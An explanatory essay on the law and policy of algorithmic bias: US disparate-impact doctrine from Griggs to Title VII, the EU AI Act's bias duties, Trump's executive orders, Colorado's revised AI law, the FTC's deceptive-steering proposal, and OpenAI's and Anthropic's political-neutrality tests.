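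Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department until federal law banned this in 1965. The company then began requiring new employees to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests to get any of the better jobs. At the time, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired earlier without a diploma were still doing their work well. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers, holding that good intentions do not excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job.

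The justices noted that segregated schools had given the Black workers an inferior education, so the diploma rule relied on accurate records of an unjust disadvantage. But they did not ask Duke Power to make up for the schools, and the company could have kept the rule if the work had required a diploma. Hellman would ask more of the company, because she thinks employers have some reason to be lenient even about skills the job requires.

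In 1991, Congress wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employment statute. A worker must first show that a practice has a disproportionate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have since 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of a disproportionate effect. If a model selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the employer should expect to have to justify using the model.

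A model trained on past decisions can easily have a disparate impact without any disparate treatment. The penalty for women at St George's would be disparate treatment under American law. A modern developer may delete the applicant's sex, have no wish to exclude anyone and still produce a model that scores women lower because of other details that correlate with sex. Barocas and Selbst described this kind of unintended discrimination to lawyers. The employer's defence then depends heavily on what the model was trained to predict. If it learned from past hiring decisions, its accuracy shows only that it predicts what recruiters would have done. The employer has a much better defence if the model learned from sound measures of performance, even where past injustice caused the gap.

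Courts have begun to apply the rule to software. *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026), a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union to a federal regulator, cites the case of a man rejected for more than 100 jobs at employers that used screening tools from the software company Workday. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed his disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed, but it had not yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

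### When the correction is the violation

The employer with the 70% ratio also may not add points to women's scores or give women a lower cut-off. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to bar employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court counts a model's score as an employment test score, an employer may not use the separate thresholds that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend to decision-makers who care about equality.

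The two rules can leave an employer little room. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. In 2023 the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A college that kept an accurate predictor and admitted members of one race at a lower score would now face serious legal risk.

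Corrections that don't use an individual's group membership are legally safer. A hospital can train its model to predict illness instead of cost, and an employer can drop a test unrelated to the job. A developer could also train several models and, among those that predict about equally well, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. Every applicant would face the same model and cut-off, though a critic might still object that the developer chose the model with race in mind.

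### Europe's duty to look for bias

American discrimination law mostly takes effect after someone has been turned away. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers before anyone uses their systems. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, deciding admission to education and assessing creditworthiness.

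Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases, but only those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. They must take particular care where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify.

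Article 10 separately requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. A faithful record of unequal schooling could meet that standard. The provider would still have to examine it for bias, because EU law, like American law, prohibits some neutral rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage. EU law calls this indirect discrimination, but allows such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

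A provider usually has to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model turns away more people from an ethnic minority. EU privacy law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation. As adopted, Article 10 makes an exception where such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The provider must have no adequate substitute, such as synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

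Providers were to comply with Article 10 from August 2, 2026, but that year the EU postponed the deadline to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. So an applicant rejected by a biased model today can rely on Europe's older discrimination laws but not yet on Article 10.

### The order against disparate-impact liability

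In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that the law guarantees people equal opportunity and treatment as individuals, not equal outcomes for groups. In his view, the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. He said employers therefore have to consider race and balance their workforces accordingly to avoid being sued, and that they stop using good tests of ability. He concluded that the doctrine violates the Constitution because it requires the discrimination it was meant to prevent.

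Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any statute or regulation, including Title VII. He also ordered them to review pending cases and existing court settlements, and asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides similar state laws. A president cannot repeal a statute by order, so workers can still bring their own suits, but without the help of federal investigators and lawyers. That help matters a great deal when the evidence is inside a company's software.

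The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* argues that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law. That is a fair criticism of the order's account of the presumption. Duke Power lost because it could not show that its tests related to the work, and an employer that can show this may keep its test unless there is a less harmful alternative. The order's concern about incentives is harder to dismiss. Proving that a test predicts performance costs money, and a cautious firm might find it cheaper to make its hiring numbers match across groups.

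### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that it required organisations that use AI to take steps to prevent such discrimination. The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in April 2026, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

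The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and contains no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must tell people when software materially influences a decision about something such as a job, a home, a loan or a place at school. If the decision is adverse, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then have incorrect personal data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider. Developers must tell the companies that use their system which categories of data they trained it on.

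These rights are better suited to correcting errors about an individual than bias in training data. An applicant can correct a missing degree, but the act does not require a company to correct a score or a prediction. If the model learned from recruiters who undervalued women, every fact in a woman's file may be right and her score still too low. A human reviewer might notice, although the doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues corrected little of the hospital software's error. The act leaves this kind of bias to Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. It confirms that developers and users can both be liable under those laws, in proportion to their fault, and that using software is no excuse. It may also make discrimination suits easier, because people will know that software was involved.

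Businesses still find Colorado's law burdensome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state's draft rules go beyond the act and are unworkable in places. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which would not bind it later. Connecticut has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, employers there cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to an automated system.

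### Whether removing bias deceives the user

In December 2025 Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws on AI. In the order, he accused Colorado of making companies "embed ideological bias". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* replies that Colorado's original law did not expressly require this, though it did require protection against algorithmic discrimination.

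The FTC (2026) published its proposal in July, after a 2–0 vote. It reasons that users expect an AI system to be accurate and to pursue the aims they give it, so a company that steers outputs towards something else without telling them may deceive them. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* lists equity and the correction of historical injustices among the aims that concern the agency. Under the proposal, complying with a state law would not excuse deception, and federal law would override a state law that forces a company to deceive its customers. In a summary reprinted as Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC adds that a company may be able to avoid deception by disclosing its aims clearly.

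Civil rights groups answered that the proposal wrongly assumes an uncorrected model is accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) argues that historical discrimination shapes training data and so makes outputs inaccurate. The committee found no documented case of a company deceiving a consumer by complying with such a law. It thinks it would be bizarre to call a company deceptive for trying to fix a tenant-screening program that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black ones.

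The ACLU distinguishes speech from conduct. A developer who decides how a chatbot should discuss politics is making editorial choices, which the Constitution protects from the government. A company that uses a model to choose tenants or employees is engaging in conduct, and the state can forbid it from discriminating, just as it can a landlord. The distinction would also protect a chatbot's answers from a state that wanted them to promote equality.

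Each side has good examples. The FTC fears results like Google's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, and prompts like those in the experiment by Wang and colleagues that led models to deny real differences. The civil rights groups have in mind cases like the hospital software, where correcting the bias gave a truer picture of who was ill. But the Lawyers' Committee bases its argument on accuracy, which does not cover records that are accurate but unjust. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects to the idea that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. The American property-tax data support that objection, although they do not show that every attempt is harmless.

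The proposal may also affect more than AI. The FTC directs its argument at Colorado's revised act, which leaves discrimination to ordinary anti-discrimination law. If obeying that law can count as deception, companies could face the same charge for obeying much older civil rights laws, as the Lawyers' Committee warns.

The administration and the civil rights groups both say they oppose bias, but they define it differently. Suppose an employer's test passes 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The administration considers the test unbiased because the same rule applies to everyone, and thinks adjusting for race would introduce bias. The civil rights groups expect equal access except where the job requires otherwise, so they think the employer has to justify the 20-point gap. Evidence that the test predicts job performance could reduce their disagreement in this case, but it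 would not settle who should bear the burden of proof when nobody has such evidence.

### Political neutrality

In July 2025, Trump signed another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which concerns what language models write. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts facts. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents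 from vendors, such as usage policies and summaries of how a model was built and tested.

The order governs purchases and does not restrict what companies may sell to anyone else. It also leaves much undefined. Before testing a chatbot, a developer has to choose what it should be neutral towards, much as Phillips-Brown's newspaper had to choose between neutrality towards candidates and neutrality towards parties.

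OpenAI published its definition of political bias in October 2025. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then marked answers down for dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. The baseline is an assistant that stays level-headed whatever the tone of the question. OpenAI found that its models showed the most bias on emotionally charged questions, and that strongly liberal ones led to more biased answers than strongly conservative ones. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of political bias.

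Anthropic's test, published the following month, gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as arguing for a Democratic health policy and then for a Republican one. An AI grader checks whether the model helped equally well with both. Across 1,350 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly 94% of the time, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic reports refusals separately because a model that refused every request would look perfectly even.

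The baseline here is symmetry between two American political camps, which works well for questions of value, such as how much to tax the rich, but less well where the evidence favours one camp. A model that defended both camps' claims with equal skill would score well but leave some readers misinformed. A socialist or a libertarian could also object that the test measures fairness between two positions they don't hold. The two companies' scores are not directly comparable, because a model could withhold its own opinions, as OpenAI wants, and still write a better essay for one party than the other.
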